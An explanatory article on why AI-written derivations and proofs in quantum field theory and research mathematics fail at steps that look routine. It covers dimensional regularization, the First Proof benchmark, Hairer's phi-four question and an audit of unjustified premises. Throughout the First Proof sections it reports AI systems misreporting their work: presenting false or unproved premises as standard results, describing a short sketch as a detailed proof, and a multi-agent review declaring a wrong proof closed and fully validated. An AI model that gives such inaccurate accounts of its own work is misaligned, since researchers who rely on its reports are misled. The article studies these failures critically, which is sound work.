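# Why AI-generated proofs in theoretical physics fail at subtle steps

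## Derivations, proofs and subtle steps in quantum field theory

Quantum field theory is the mathematical framework that describes particles as excitations of fields that fill space. It underlies the Standard Model of particle physics. Its calculations are long, and a wrong sign or dropped constant pages before the end can change the result. Since about 2025, physicists have given part of this work to large language models, AI systems trained on text that generate an answer piece by piece, usually after writing out their reasoning. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models derived the intermediate steps behind published results, conjectured formulas and sped up calculations. When such a derivation fails, the error tends to be in a step that looks routine.

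The best systems of late 2026 solve nearly all well-posed calculations in the field. Liu and colleagues tested 39 models, and twelve scored above 95%. Failures from 2025 and early 2026 are therefore outdated evidence. The remaining failures occur mainly in open-ended research and in proofs of a theorem other than the one people wanted.

### How a model writes a derivation

A language model processes text as small pieces, each a word, part of a word or a symbol. It computes a probability for every possible next piece based on all the text so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the computation. Most current models write out long working before they answer, so each new line of a derivation depends on the lines above it, including any that are wrong.

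Training makes correct lines more likely, but nothing tests each line before the model writes the next, unless the model writes out its own check or works as an agent with tools such as web search and code. Tools give limited help with these errors, because a computer algebra program evaluates only the expression it is given. If the model has written 4 instead of the variable for the number of dimensions, the program won't correct the mistake.

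Physics also requires more than correct algebra. In *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2025) list judgment about approximations among its requirements and find that the models of that year fell short. The physicist Matthew Schwartz remarks in Anthropic's *Vibe physics* that physics problems can also be vaguer than mathematical ones.

### Three standards of argument

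A derivation in a physics paper is a chain of calculations and arguments in which some steps rest on methods that physicists accept without proof. The standard example is the path integral, a sum over every possible history of a field that physicists routinely compute with. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization of QFT* that defining the path integral involves many choices that authors often leave implicit, so readers have to re-examine a claim based on it in each new application. Most of the support for a derivation comes from outside it, through experiments, simulations, limiting cases with known answers, and second calculations by another route.

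A mathematician's proof starts from definitions and stated hypotheses, and every inference has to follow from them. In *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official statement of one of the Millennium Prize problems, Jaffe and Witten contrast this standard with the physicist's. Textbooks describe the properties of quantum fields "at a physical level of precision", while the mathematical physicists Gårding and Wightman turned those properties into exact axioms. A theory can meet the physicist's standard long before anyone proves that it meets the mathematician's. In 1954 Yang and Mills wrote down the type of theory that now describes both nuclear forces, and physicists went on to test it by experiment and simulation, but for decades nobody could prove that the quantum theory exists in four dimensions, in the sense of satisfying such axioms. OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof in October 2026,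 and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). 4gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists*, a blog post that a former particle physicist wrote while the committee was still checking, explains that so few people had worried about the missing proof because, although the shortcuts that make a theory usable can hide subtleties, well-tested approximations usually get physicists past them.

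Proofs also have gaps, since mathematicians leave small steps to the reader and referees miss things. Douglas and colleagues recall published and generally accepted proofs in which someone later found a flaw. A formal proof leaves no steps to the reader. Its author writes it in a language such as Lean, and software checks every inference. This certifies that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions were the right ones.

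A formal proof must make every step explicit, so it runs to about five times the length of an informal one, and formalizing a single textbook page has historically taken about a week. With AI coding assistants, Douglas and colleagues formalized the free field in four dimensions, a theory whose particles never interact and which physics courses cover near the start. Oddly, one of their greatest difficulties was expressing in Lean the long algebraic calculations that physicists do routinely and that are rigorous in the right setting.

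Most of what models write about quantum field theory follows physicists' standards of rigor, which allow unproved steps. Such a step becomes an error if the method it uses fails in the case at hand.

### Infinities, counter-terms and conventions

In quantum field theory, an electron is a state of an electron field, and light consists of excitations of the electromagnetic field. Physicists have exact solutions for almost no theories in which fields interact, so they expand the answer in powers of the coupling, a number that measures the strength of the interaction. Each term corresponds to a set of Feynman diagrams, which are drawings of particles that meet, split and rejoin. The simplest diagrams require no integration, but the next ones contain a closed loop. The momentum around the loop isn't fixed, so physicists have to integrate over every possible value.

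Take an electron that emits a photon and reabsorbs it. Physicists call the effect on the electron its self-energy, and up to a constant factor it is

$$\int \frac{d^4k}{k^2}\;\gamma^\mu\,\frac{\hat p-\hat k+m}{(p-k)^2-m^2}\,\gamma_\mu .$$

Here $p$ is the electron's momentum, $m$ its mass and $k$ the photon's momentum. The matrices $\gamma^\mu$ encode the electron's spin, and a hat marks a momentum combined with them. For large $k$ the integral has five powers of $k$ in the numerators (four from $d^4k$, one from $\hat k$) and four in the denominators, so by this count it is infinite. Kazakov (2008) sets out the count for general diagrams in *Radiative Corrections, Divergences, Regularization, Renormalization, Renormalization Group and All That*.

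Physicists deal with the infinity in two stages. In the first, called regularization, they alter the integral to make it finite, in a way they can later undo. One method cuts the integral off at some large momentum. The most popular method in theories of this type is dimensional regularization, which replaces the four dimensions of spacetime with $d = 4-2\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$. The integral is then finite, and the original infinity appears as a term proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, called a pole, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

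Renormalization then removes the pole. In a theory with a single field that interacts with itself with strength $\lambda$, Kazakov finds that the simplest loop corrects the particle's mass term by

$$\frac{i\lambda m^2}{32\pi^2}\left[\frac1\varepsilon+1-\gamma_E+\log 4\pi-\log\frac{m^2}{\mu^2}\right],$$

where $\gamma_E\approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant and $\mu$ is a reference mass that the method brings in. He then adds to the Lagrangian, the expression that defines the theory, an extra term whose contribution is the same pole with the opposite sign. This is a counter-term. The two poles cancel, and the rest of the bracket is finite. The procedure is less of a cheat than it looks, because the mass and coupling in the original Lagrangian are not observable quantities. Only their renormalized values enter predictions.

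In the minimal scheme, the counter-term removes only $1/\varepsilon$. In the modified minimal scheme, it also removes $-\gamma_E+\log 4\pi$, which always accompanies the pole. The constant left in the bracket is about 2.95 in the first scheme and exactly 1 in the second, and both are correct because the symbol $m$ means something slightly different in each. The scheme, like a sign or normalization, is a convention, which can be chosen freely but must stay the same throughout a calculation. Two correct papers can therefore print different constants, and someone who combines a line from each can get a wrong result.

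### What papers leave out

No physics paper includes every step. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Grading the Unspoken* that field theorists skip some steps because experts find them self-evident or because they are hard to formalize cleanly. Researchers fill these gaps with tacit knowledge, which they pick up more from practice and conversation than from textbooks.

Kazakov's treatment of the electron self-energy is a representative example. Between the integral above and its next form, he writes "Acting in a usual way" and names three operations without showing them: passing to $4-2\varepsilon$ dimensions, simplifying the gamma matrices, and merging the two denominators into one. The omission is legitimate because an earlier lecture gives the rule for each operation, and a reader who applies those rules gets Kazakov's next line. But a reader or a model that simplifies the gamma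 matrices by the more familiar four-dimensional rule gets a plausible but incorrect result.

Approximations call for a similar distinction. One of Liu and colleagues' test problems concerns a vector particle of mass $m_A$ and a much heavier Higgs particle of mass $m_h$, and it specifies that the answer should hold for energies $m_A \lesssim E \ll m_h$. Those energies are too low to produce the Higgs particle, so one may drop it from the theory and keep only the force it induces between the vector particles. The inequality also shows where the approximation ends, since the neglected terms stop being small as $E$ approaches $m_h$.

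A declaration can be much shorter than that. When Kazakov computes how electron loops affect a photon, he sets the electron's mass $m$ to zero "for simplicity". His result contains $\log(-\mu^2/p^2)$, where $p$ is now the photon's momentum. This is a good approximation when $p^2$ is large compared with $m^2$, but it fails as $p$ goes to zero, because the logarithm grows without limit while the answer for a real, massive electron stays finite. Because he declared the assumption, a reader can work out this range. If an author presented the same algebra without the remark and then applied the formula to processes with small $p$, the missing mass would be a hidden simplification, meaning an assumption that makes the problem easier and that the author neither states as an assumption nor justifies.

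### A subtle step worked in full

A subtle step is one that looks routine but is valid only under a condition that the formula itself does not show. The gamma matrices in the self-energy supply a small example. There is one matrix for each direction of spacetime, and they obey

$$\gamma^\mu\gamma^\nu+\gamma^\nu\gamma^\mu=2g^{\mu\nu},$$

where $g^{\mu\nu}$ is the metric, the array of numbers that defines distances in spacetime. A repeated index stands for a sum over all directions, which gives $\gamma^\mu\gamma_\mu=d$, the number of dimensions. To simplify the product in the self-energy, exchange its first two matrices:

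$$\gamma^\mu\gamma^\nu\gamma_\mu=(2g^{\mu\nu}-\gamma^\nu\gamma^\mu)\gamma_\mu=2\gamma^\nu-d\,\gamma^\nu=-(d-2)\gamma^\nu .$$

The contraction $\gamma^\mu\gamma^\nu\gamma_\mu$ equals $-2\gamma^\nu$ in four dimensions and $-(2-2\varepsilon)\gamma^\nu$ in $4-2\varepsilon$ dimensions. Nobody can write down a non-integer number of matrices, and Kazakov says that the passage to a non-integer dimension is not unique. It is usable because it follows a single self-consistent set of rules, which includes $\gamma^\mu\gamma_\mu=4-2\varepsilon$.

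Now let the loop integral supply a factor $1/\varepsilon$. The coefficient of $\gamma^\nu$ is

$$-(2-2\varepsilon)\cdot\frac1\varepsilon=-\frac2\varepsilon+2 .$$

Someone who sets $d=4$ in the gamma matrices first gets

$$-2\cdot\frac1\varepsilon=-\frac2\varepsilon .$$

The counter-term removes $-2/\varepsilon$ in both calculations, leaving 2 in the correct one and 0 in the incorrect one. An actual integral also has a finite part $c$, which adds $-2c$ to both results, so they still differ by 2.

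The wrong version combines a first line that holds in $d=4$ with a second that holds in $d=4-2\varepsilon$, but each line looks correct on its own. The first, $\gamma^\mu\gamma^\nu\gamma_\mu=-2\gamma^\nu$, is a standard identity in four dimensions, and it contains no $d$ to show that it depends on the dimension. The second gives the integral as $1/\varepsilon$, which is the result in dimensional regularization, and the multiplication in the third is right. In the last line the pole cancels against the counter-term because its coefficient is correct, so a physicist who checks only that the infinities cancel will miss the error.

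The unstated condition is that whatever multiplies the identity must stay finite as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. If the integral converges, the shortcut is safe because the error, $2\varepsilon$ times a finite number, vanishes in the limit. The shortcut is also safe for every diagram without loops and many with them, so the four-dimensional rule works often enough to become a habit.

In the full self-energy the numerator becomes $-2(1-\varepsilon)(\hat p-\hat k)+(4-2\varepsilon)m$. Kazakov's result, apart from a common factor $-ie^2/16\pi^2$ in which $e$ is the electron's charge, begins

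$$-\frac{\hat p-4m}{\varepsilon}+\hat p-2m+\dots$$

The finite piece $\hat p-2m$ comes entirely from $\varepsilon$ multiplying $1/\varepsilon$. Setting $d=4$ in the numerator removes this piece but leaves the pole and all the terms represented by the dots unchanged.

For the self-energy alone, a finite counter-term could absorb the loss, because both $\hat p$ and $m$ already occur in the Lagrangian. But the symmetry of electrodynamics ties the self-energy to a second loop diagram, the correction to the point where an electron meets a photon. This relation, called a Ward identity, requires the derivative of the first quantity to match the second. Kazakov's expressions satisfy it, as one can verify for a massless electron and a photon of zero momentum. The second diagram contains two gamma-matrix contractions of this type, and there the shortcut loses $-2\gamma^\mu$. In units of $e^2/16\pi^2$,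 one side of the identity then shifts by one $\gamma^\mu$ and the other by two, so they no longer agree. Dimensional reduction is a consistent method with four-dimensional gamma matrices, but it has its own rules about which sums run over four dimensions and which over $d$.

Even the definition of $\varepsilon$ is a convention. The lecture notes *Field Theory and Standard Model* use $d=4-\varepsilon$, so the gamma matrices give $-(2-\varepsilon)$ and the integral gives $2/\varepsilon$. The product is $-4/\varepsilon+2$, with the same finite part as before. Combining the gamma factor from those notes with the pole from Kazakov's gives a finite part of 1, and the opposite combination gives 4.

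### Kinds of error

Models' derivations go wrong in several ways. Hidden simplifications do the most damage when they affect a premise the conclusion depends on. With a borrowed formula, the model takes a result that is true in one setting and uses it in another without checking its conditions. For instance, the rule that a certain loop integral vanishes for a massless particle fails if the particle has mass. In question substitution, the model solves a related, usually easier problem and presents the result as the answer to the one asked. In an unsupported correct answer, the final result is right but the written derivation does not establish it. Grading that scores only the final result gives such an answer full marks. A formal proof can also use only valid inferences and still prove a different statement from the one claimed.

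## Hidden simplifications and unproved premises

A simplification is hidden if the author relies on a claim without declaring it as an assumption or justifying it with a proof or a source that contains one. The claim may still be true. It is a load-bearing premise if the conclusion no longer follows when the claim is removed.

A declared approximation, such as Kazakov's massless electron, differs from a hidden simplification because the author names the assumption. A skipped routine step has a known argument behind it, which a specialist could write out from the stated hypotheses. It looks like a hidden simplification on the page because the argument is missing in both cases, and often the only way to tell them apart is to try to supply it. An invented citation refers to a paper or lemma that does not exist, or to a real paper that lacks the result. Readers can detect it by checking the source,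 which they cannot do for a hidden simplification because it cites none.

Some unstated assumptions are harmless because everyone in the field makes them. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an example from First Proof, a test of AI systems on unpublished research mathematics. One question concerns semisimple Lie groups, a class of continuous symmetry groups. In this context, specialists assume that the groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them faithfully, although some semisimple Lie groups are not. A proof by the AI system Aletheia left this condition unstated, which was acceptable, but it also contained a well-hidden fatal error. The researchers added the linearity condition to the proof before testing whether their automated checker could find that error.

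Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, call hidden simplifications "premise smuggling" and distinguish an explicit form from an implicit one. In the explicit form, the proof asserts the claim as background knowledge, with a phrase such as "this is a fundamental result". In the implicit form, the proof never states the claim, but takes an operation that is valid in one setting and uses it in another. The gamma-matrix shortcut is implicit because no line states that $d=4$. Borrowed formulas are often implicit cases too, because the proof assumes without saying so that the formula's conditions hold.

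### First Proof and Hairer's question

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had already answered each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less, and had kept the answers off the internet so that a model could not recall them. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February.

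On 4 and 5 February they ran the questions on Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, then among the strongest public models. They used two prompts, one of which discouraged web search, and didn't coax the models toward better answers. Each mathematician commented on the best answers to his or her own question, without a scoring scheme. Only two of these answers, to Questions 9 and 10, were essentially correct, and the one to Question 10 needed less computation than the human solution. Most of the others only appeared to be complete proofs. ChatGPT's response to Question 6 included a statement that it could not answer and a correct partial result.

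Question 1 came from the mathematician Martin Hairer. It concerns the phi-four theory, one of the few quantum field theories with interactions that mathematicians have constructed rigorously. In the form Hairer uses, time becomes one more dimension of space, and the theory becomes a probability measure $\mu$, a rule that assigns probabilities to sets of field configurations. Space is a three-dimensional box with opposite faces glued together. Formally, a configuration $\Phi$ has a probability density proportional to

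$$\exp\left(-\int\left(\tfrac12|\nabla\Phi|^2+\tfrac14\Phi^4-\tfrac C2\Phi^2\right)dx\right).$$

The first term penalizes rapid variation, the second makes the field interact with itself, and the third is a counter-term. A typical field is so rough that it has no finite value at a point, only averages over regions, so $\Phi^4$ is infinite and $C$ has to be infinite too. Replacing the interaction and its counter-term with an ordinary mass term gives the Gaussian free field, a measure $\nu$ under which particles never interact.

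Two measures are equivalent if they give probability zero to exactly the same sets. They are mutually singular if some set has probability one under the first and zero under the second. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin and ten tosses of a coin with a 51% chance of heads have the same possible outcomes, so their measures are equivalent. With infinitely many tosses, the fraction of heads tends to 0.50 for one coin and 0.51 for the other, so the measures are mutually singular, and a single infinite record is enough to identify the coin with certainty. A field also has infinitely many independent ways to vary, so a small difference between two of its measures can likewise make them mutually singular.

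Hairer asked whether $\mu$ is equivalent to the shifted measure $T_\psi\mu$, obtained by adding a fixed smooth function $\psi$, not identically zero, to every configuration. It is not, because the two measures are mutually singular for every such $\psi$ and every non-zero interaction strength.

### Why three dimensions differ from two

In two dimensions, the phi-four measure is equivalent to the free field measure in finite volume, but in three dimensions the two are mutually singular. Hairer remarks that the boundary lies, in a sense, at dimension 8/3, and power counting gives the same number.

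Let $G(x-y)$ be the free field's covariance, the average of $\Phi(x)\Phi(y)$. As $x$ approaches $y$, $G$ grows like $|x-y|^{-(d-2)}$ in $d>2$ dimensions, and only logarithmically in two. To turn the free field into the phi-four measure, one would multiply the probability of each configuration by a weight, the exponential of minus the renormalized integral of $\Phi^4/4$. The variance of that integral is proportional to the integral of $G^4$, which converges near $x=y$ if $4(d-2)<d$, that is, if $d<8/3$. In two dimensions, therefore, the weight is finite and positive for almost every configuration, and a further estimate shows that its average is finite. Multiplying by such a weight cannot change which sets have probability zero, so the measures are equivalent. The volume has to be finite because small differences accumulate in an infinite one, as they do with the coins.

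In three dimensions the variance diverges and the weight is no longer well defined. This alone doesn't prove that the measures are mutually singular, but the literature had established that they are long before the test. James Glimm observed the corresponding fact about the quantum theory in 1968. *The Φ^4_3 measure via Girsanov’s theorem* (Barashkov and Gubinelli, 2020) gives a self-contained proof, and *Singularity of solutions to singular SPDEs* (Hairer, Kusuoka and Nagoji, 2024) derives the result from a general condition.

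Equivalence under shifts is a weaker property, so it could have held in three dimensions even though equivalence to the free field fails there. The corresponding count uses $\Phi^3$ instead of $\Phi^4$, and the condition $3(d-2)<d$ gives $d<3$. Three dimensions is the borderline case, and Hairer's question is whether equivalence under shifts holds there.

### What the shift does to the counter-term

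The constant in the counter-term is $C=3c_1-9c_2$, where $c_1$ is the average of $\Phi^2$ in the free field. The constant $c_2$ comes from a two-loop diagram, diverges only logarithmically, and is not needed in two dimensions.

To compare the shifted measure with the original, replace $\Phi$ by $\Phi-\psi$ in the formal density and divide by the density at $\Phi$. Most of the resulting exponent is harmless or looks so. One piece of the integrand is

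$$\tfrac12\psi^2\left(3\Phi^2-C\right)=\tfrac32\psi^2\left(\Phi^2-c_1\right)+\tfrac92\,c_2\,\psi^2 .$$

The combination $\Phi^2-c_1$ is well behaved, because the subtraction removes the infinity. The last term contains no random field, only an infinite constant multiplied by the square of the shift, and nothing cancels it. This suggests that the density ratio collapses and the measures are mutually singular. In two dimensions $c_2$ is absent, and the same calculation leaves no divergent term.

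Hairer calls this a "tempting heuristic" and lists two faults in it. First, the exponent also contains $\psi(\Phi^3-C\Phi)$, which looks as harmless as the quadratic term, but $\Phi^3-C\Phi$ does not define a random field in three dimensions because its covariance would behave like $|x-y|^{-3}$, whose integral diverges. Second, a badly behaved density does not imply a badly behaved measure. Hairer's counterexample multiplies the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 by $e^{-f_n}$, where $f_n(x)=c_n+n\cos(nx)$. For suitable constants $c_n$, the measures converge to the uniform distribution even though the functions $f_n$ oscillate more and more wildly. A model that presented the heuristic as a proof would therefore have the right answer without having proved it.

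The actual proof, by Hairer and Jacopo Peroni, finds an event that distinguishes the two measures. Let $\Phi_N$ be the field with all waves of frequency above $N$ removed, and let $C_N$ be the counter-term constant at that cutoff, now finite. The event is that

$$\frac{1}{(\log N)^{\gamma}}\int\left(\Phi_N^3-C_N\Phi_N\right)\psi\,dx\;\longrightarrow\;0$$

as $N$ runs through the powers of two. Any exponent $\gamma$ between 1/2 and 1 will do. Under the original measure, the random fluctuations of the integral grow no faster than about $\sqrt{\log N}$, so the division sends them to zero and the event has probability one. Shifting the field adds several terms that stay finite, and also $9c_{2,N}\int\psi_N\psi\,dx$, where $c_{2,N}$ and $\psi_N$ are the versions of $c_2$ and $\psi$ at the cutoff. This term grows at least as fast as $\log N$ and overwhelms the division. The event then has probability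 zero. The divergent constant from the heuristic is still what separates the measures, but the proof measures it against the size of the fluctuations instead of putting it into a density that does not exist.

### An argument that starts from a false premise

In some runs the model took as its premise that the phi-four measure in three dimensions is equivalent to the free field. Hairer comments that it then correctly deduced the incorrect answer. The deduction needs only three relations, where $\sim$ means "is equivalent to":

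$$\mu\sim\nu,\qquad \nu\sim T_\psi\nu,\qquad T_\psi\nu\sim T_\psi\mu .$$

The middle relation is the Cameron–Martin theorem, which holds for the free field and smooth shifts. The last relation is the first with both sides shifted. Together, the three relations give $\mu\sim T_\psi\mu$. In two dimensions the first relation is a known result, so the proof would be sound. In three dimensions the middle relation still holds, but the first is false and therefore so is the last, and the notation doesn't indicate the dimension.

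The premise is also a stronger claim than the one in question. Hairer's question is interesting only because equivalence to the free field fails, so a model that assumes this equivalence has already assumed its answer. The error is in the first line, and a referee who checks only the inferences after it will find nothing wrong.

In another answer, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro relied on a true premise without proving it. The model quoted a note that Hairer had once put on his homepage and described it as containing a detailed proof, but the note gave only a very short sketch. With the right source, the model used a true premise instead of a false one, but it still did not supply the rigorous proof requested in the prompt.

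The false answer also survived review by other models. *A First Proof Sprint* (Corneli, 2026) describes three days of work on the ten questions, in which several instances of Claude wrote proofs and OpenAI's Codex criticized them. The draft concludes that the measures are equivalent. Its headings follow the same steps, starting with "Absolute continuity with respect to the GFF" (the Gaussian free field), then Cameron–Martin theory, then the shift of the interacting measure. Corneli lists the problem as mathematically closed, with a complete validation record.

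### An audit of eight proofs

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee used the mathematicians' comments in *First Proof* to sort the failures into four types: invented citations, smuggled premises, silent reformulation (on Question 3, the model solved an easier problem), and local steps that don't fit together globally (as on Question 8). These types can overlap. On Question 2, a model appealed to a "standard Howe-vector existence result" whose central condition never holds, according to the question's author, Paul Nelson. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee count this as an invented citation, but the model named no paper, and the error could equally count as a hidden simplification.

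They then generated new proofs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using *First Proof*'s prompt. They ran Questions 1, 2 and 5 three times each and lost one run to a usage limit, which left eight proofs. None was correct. A program extracted 22 citations, matched 16 to real papers and left six undecided. The audit did not confirm that any were invented. A manual reading found that every proof depended on at least one premise it did not justify.

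| Proof | Unjustified premise | Did the detector flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, run 1 | The phi-four measure is equivalent to the free field | Yes |
| Question 1, run 2 | Averages of the renormalized square and cube of the field are finite | Yes |
| Question 1, run 3 | A formula for shifting renormalized powers covers the whole counter-term | No |
| Question 2, run 1 | A known integral formula still applies after the question modifies the integrand | No |
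| Question 2, run 2 | No choice of test functions can cancel certain infinities | Yes |
| Question 5, run 1 | Results from the classical setting hold unchanged in the new one | No |
| Question 5, run 2 | One claim "follows directly from the definition", another from a "standard argument" | Yes, twice |
| Question 5, run 3 | Results from the classical setting hold unchanged in the new one | No |

The three proofs of Question 1 all reach the wrong answer, but by different arguments. Run 1 contains the false premise that Hairer saw, followed by "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." Run 2 instead cites as a standard result that the field, its renormalized square and its renormalized cube all have finite averages against smooth functions in the free field, without mentioning equivalence at that step. This result holds in two dimensions but fails for the cube in three, because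 of the $|x-y|^{-3}$ covariance that Hairer points out.

Run 3 uses the formula

$$:\!(u+\psi)^n\!:\;=\sum_k\binom nk\,\psi^k:\!u^{\,n-k}\!:$$

where $u$ is the field and the colons mark powers with the free field's infinities subtracted. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee write that this identity fails in three dimensions without further renormalization. That needs a qualification, since Hairer's own proof expands the shifted cube in just this way at finite $N$. The formula is exact for powers that subtract only $c_1$. But the phi-four theory in three dimensions also subtracts a term with $c_2$, and shifting the field inside that term produces the divergent $9c_2\psi$, which the formula leaves out. Someone could check every line of the algebra and still miss the error.

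### What the detector missed

The detector first searches for sentences with phrases such as "well-known", "standard argument", "clearly" or "fundamental result". A small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then reads each sentence with some of the surrounding text. It confirms a flag only if the claim is non-trivial, the argument depends on it, and the text it reads contains neither a proof nor a citation. The search found six sentences and the model confirmed five, all of which matched the manual reading. The five flags were in four proofs, and the detector missed the other four.

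In all four misses, the model implicitly applied a theorem or an algebraic rule outside its setting, using none of the search phrases. Catching these errors requires enough mathematical understanding to compare a theorem's hypotheses with the situation in the proof. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee estimate that a second pass making this comparison for every named theorem would have caught three of the four. The fourth, the shift formula in run 3, involves no named theorem and probably requires an algebraic test.

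Five correct flags out of five is weaker evidence than it sounds. The small model crashed before judging the sixth flagged sentence, which the audit leaves out of the count. That sentence used "well-known" for an elementary fact, so it was the one flag likely to be a false alarm. The audit also included no correct proofs, in which a detector might raise false alarms about ordinary background facts. Finding errors in four of the eight proofs would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 16% to 84% if the proofs were an independent random sample, but they come from only three questions.

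### Does the audit apply to stronger models?

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee acknowledge that eight proofs are very few, that a single reader judged them, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash was a mid-tier model well below the ones that *First Proof* tested. They also chose their three questions because the mathematicians had already reported invented citations or unproved premises on them.

Another problem is that the eight-out-of-eight result was partly inevitable. All five proofs of Questions 1 and 2 reach a false conclusion, and any proof of a false statement must contain an unjustified step. The audit's main contribution is to locate those steps, which were in sentences and operations that looked like common knowledge rather than in algebra slips or invented papers. We can't infer anything about other models from the 100% rate.

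Stronger models made the same kind of error, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on the audit. Hairer saw the false premise in *First Proof*'s own tests. On Question 7, Shmuel Weinberger found proofs that implicitly assumed Euler characteristics are multiplicative in finite covers, which is true for finite complexes but false for some infinite ones.

The problem was still common a few months later, in the second round of June 2026. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves on ten new problems, and 30 expert referees graded the anonymized solutions. The referees repeatedly found solutions that worked out routine parts in meticulous detail but gave little attention to the hardest steps, sometimes leaving key claims to "standard arguments". One rejected solution, from a system built on GPT-5.5 Pro, relied on a lemma for which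 the referees constructed an explicit counterexample. The system had presented the lemma as a consequence of published work, but it does not seem to appear in the cited sources.

A system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose run also had technical faults, produced another rejected solution. The problem asked for a bound on a variant of the paper Möbius band, a strip whose ends are joined after a half twist. The system applied a published theorem about ordinary paper bands. The referees said that this theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, and that it did not apply because the maps in the problem stretch and shrink lengths, while paper does not.

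### Later results in First Proof

Other AI systems also attempted the February questions. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its attempts on 14 February and, after hearing from experts, believed at least five of its proofs were correct. Aletheia produced a valid proof for Question 7 as well as the invalid one.

Results from the first round are uncertain because nobody controlled how participants worked. Harvard FAS reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was often unclear how much human mathematicians had guided the AI. In the later rounds, the organizers ran every system themselves and allowed no human input.

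In June, at least one system produced a passing solution for seven of the ten problems. The best was *ProofCouncil* (2026), a harness, meaning software that calls models many times and has them check work. Its developers count six correct solutions, while First Proof's later comparison implies seven. By the developers' count, a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four of the nine problems they compared.

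The third round, in October 2026, used problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages, compared with about five in February. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil answered nine of the ten correctly and that GPT-6 Astra, queried directly, answered seven, at a cost of $36 for all ten. Every problem was solved by at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the other three systems' results as four for MerLean, three for Anthropic's Siege and none for Humanize. Humanize ran on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, and reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the model that had quoted Hairer's note.

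This round also introduced negative scores for wrong solutions, so a system scored higher by submitting nothing than by submitting a proof with a false premise. Siege declined to submit five of its ten solutions. Referees scored the crediting of earlier work separately from correctness, and the two scores differed even for the best model, GPT-6 Astra, whose citations were adequate in only four of its ten solutions. ProofCouncil, which uses GPT-6 Astra as a base model, had adequate citations in seven.

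## Familiar formulas used outside the setting where they hold

A borrowed formula is a result that is true in one setting and that an author uses in another without checking that its conditions hold there. The error is harder to spot than an unsupported assertion because the formula has a source, often a textbook that includes the derivation. Its units are usually right, and specialists recognize it. The theorem about paper Möbius bands in *First Proof*'s second round, for instance, had already been published. A literature check confirms only that the formula exists, not that its conditions hold in the new problem.

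### A research calculation under supervision

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist and textbook author, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 step by step through a complete research calculation in the theory of the strong nuclear force. He had first asked all the leading models for the finished paper in a single prompt, and they had all failed. He gave Claude only text prompts and never edited its files or pasted in his own calculations, though he allowed text from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. He chose a problem of the kind he gives second-year graduate students, which he was confident he could solve himself, so that he could check every step.

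The three models drafted a plan of 102 tasks, and Claude worked through them, keeping a separate file of notes on each. After three days it had a 20-page draft that looked professional. Schwartz then read the draft closely, and most of the remaining time went into finding and fixing errors. The project took about 110 drafts and 36 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. He estimates that it would have taken him three to five months without AI. Schwartz presents the result in *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), where he credits Claude with all the calculations and takes responsibility for the content himself.

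His account of the work appeared on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and he is enthusiastic overall. The account covers one project and doesn't count how often each error occurred, but he describes the errors frankly and usually explains how he found them.

### The C-parameter and the Sudakov shoulder

When an electron and a positron annihilate at high energy, they can produce a quark and an antiquark, which may radiate gluons, the carriers of the strong force. Each energetic quark or gluon turns into a narrow spray of particles called a jet. The C-parameter describes the shape of the whole event with one number, from 0 for two jets back to back to 1 for particles spread evenly in all directions. For massless particles with energies $E_i$, angles $\theta_{ij}$ between them and total energy $Q$, it is

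$$C=\frac{3}{Q^2}\sum_{i<j}E_iE_j\sin^2\theta_{ij}.$$

The momenta of three particles lie in a plane because they add up to zero. The C-parameter of three particles is largest when they have equal energies and fly apart at 120°. Each of the three pairs then contributes $\tfrac19\cdot\tfrac34$ to the sum, which gives $C=3/4$. A larger value requires at least four particles, with some momentum out of the plane.

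The simplest prediction, with three particles, has a finite height just below $C=3/4$ and drops to zero above it. The next order adds events with four particles, and there the prediction grows like $\ln^2(C-3/4)$ as $C$ approaches 3/4 from above. The real distribution has no such spike at this point, which is called the Sudakov shoulder. Higher orders bring higher powers of the same logarithm, so adding one or two more orders doesn't help. Physicists instead sum the largest logarithms from all orders, a method called resummation.

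A factorization formula makes the sum possible. Let $c=\tfrac83(C-\tfrac34)$ be the rescaled distance above the shoulder. The logarithms arise because the process involves three very different energies: $Q$ for the production of the three original particles, about $Q\sqrt c$ for radiation inside a jet, and about $Qc$ for the weak gluons between jets. The formula gives each energy its own function:

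$$K(c)=H\int dm_1^2\,dm_2^2\,dm_3^2\,dk\;J_q(m_1^2)\,J_{\bar q}(m_2^2)\,J_g(m_3^2)\,S(k)\;\delta(cQ^2-m_1^2-m_2^2-m_3^2-Qk).$$

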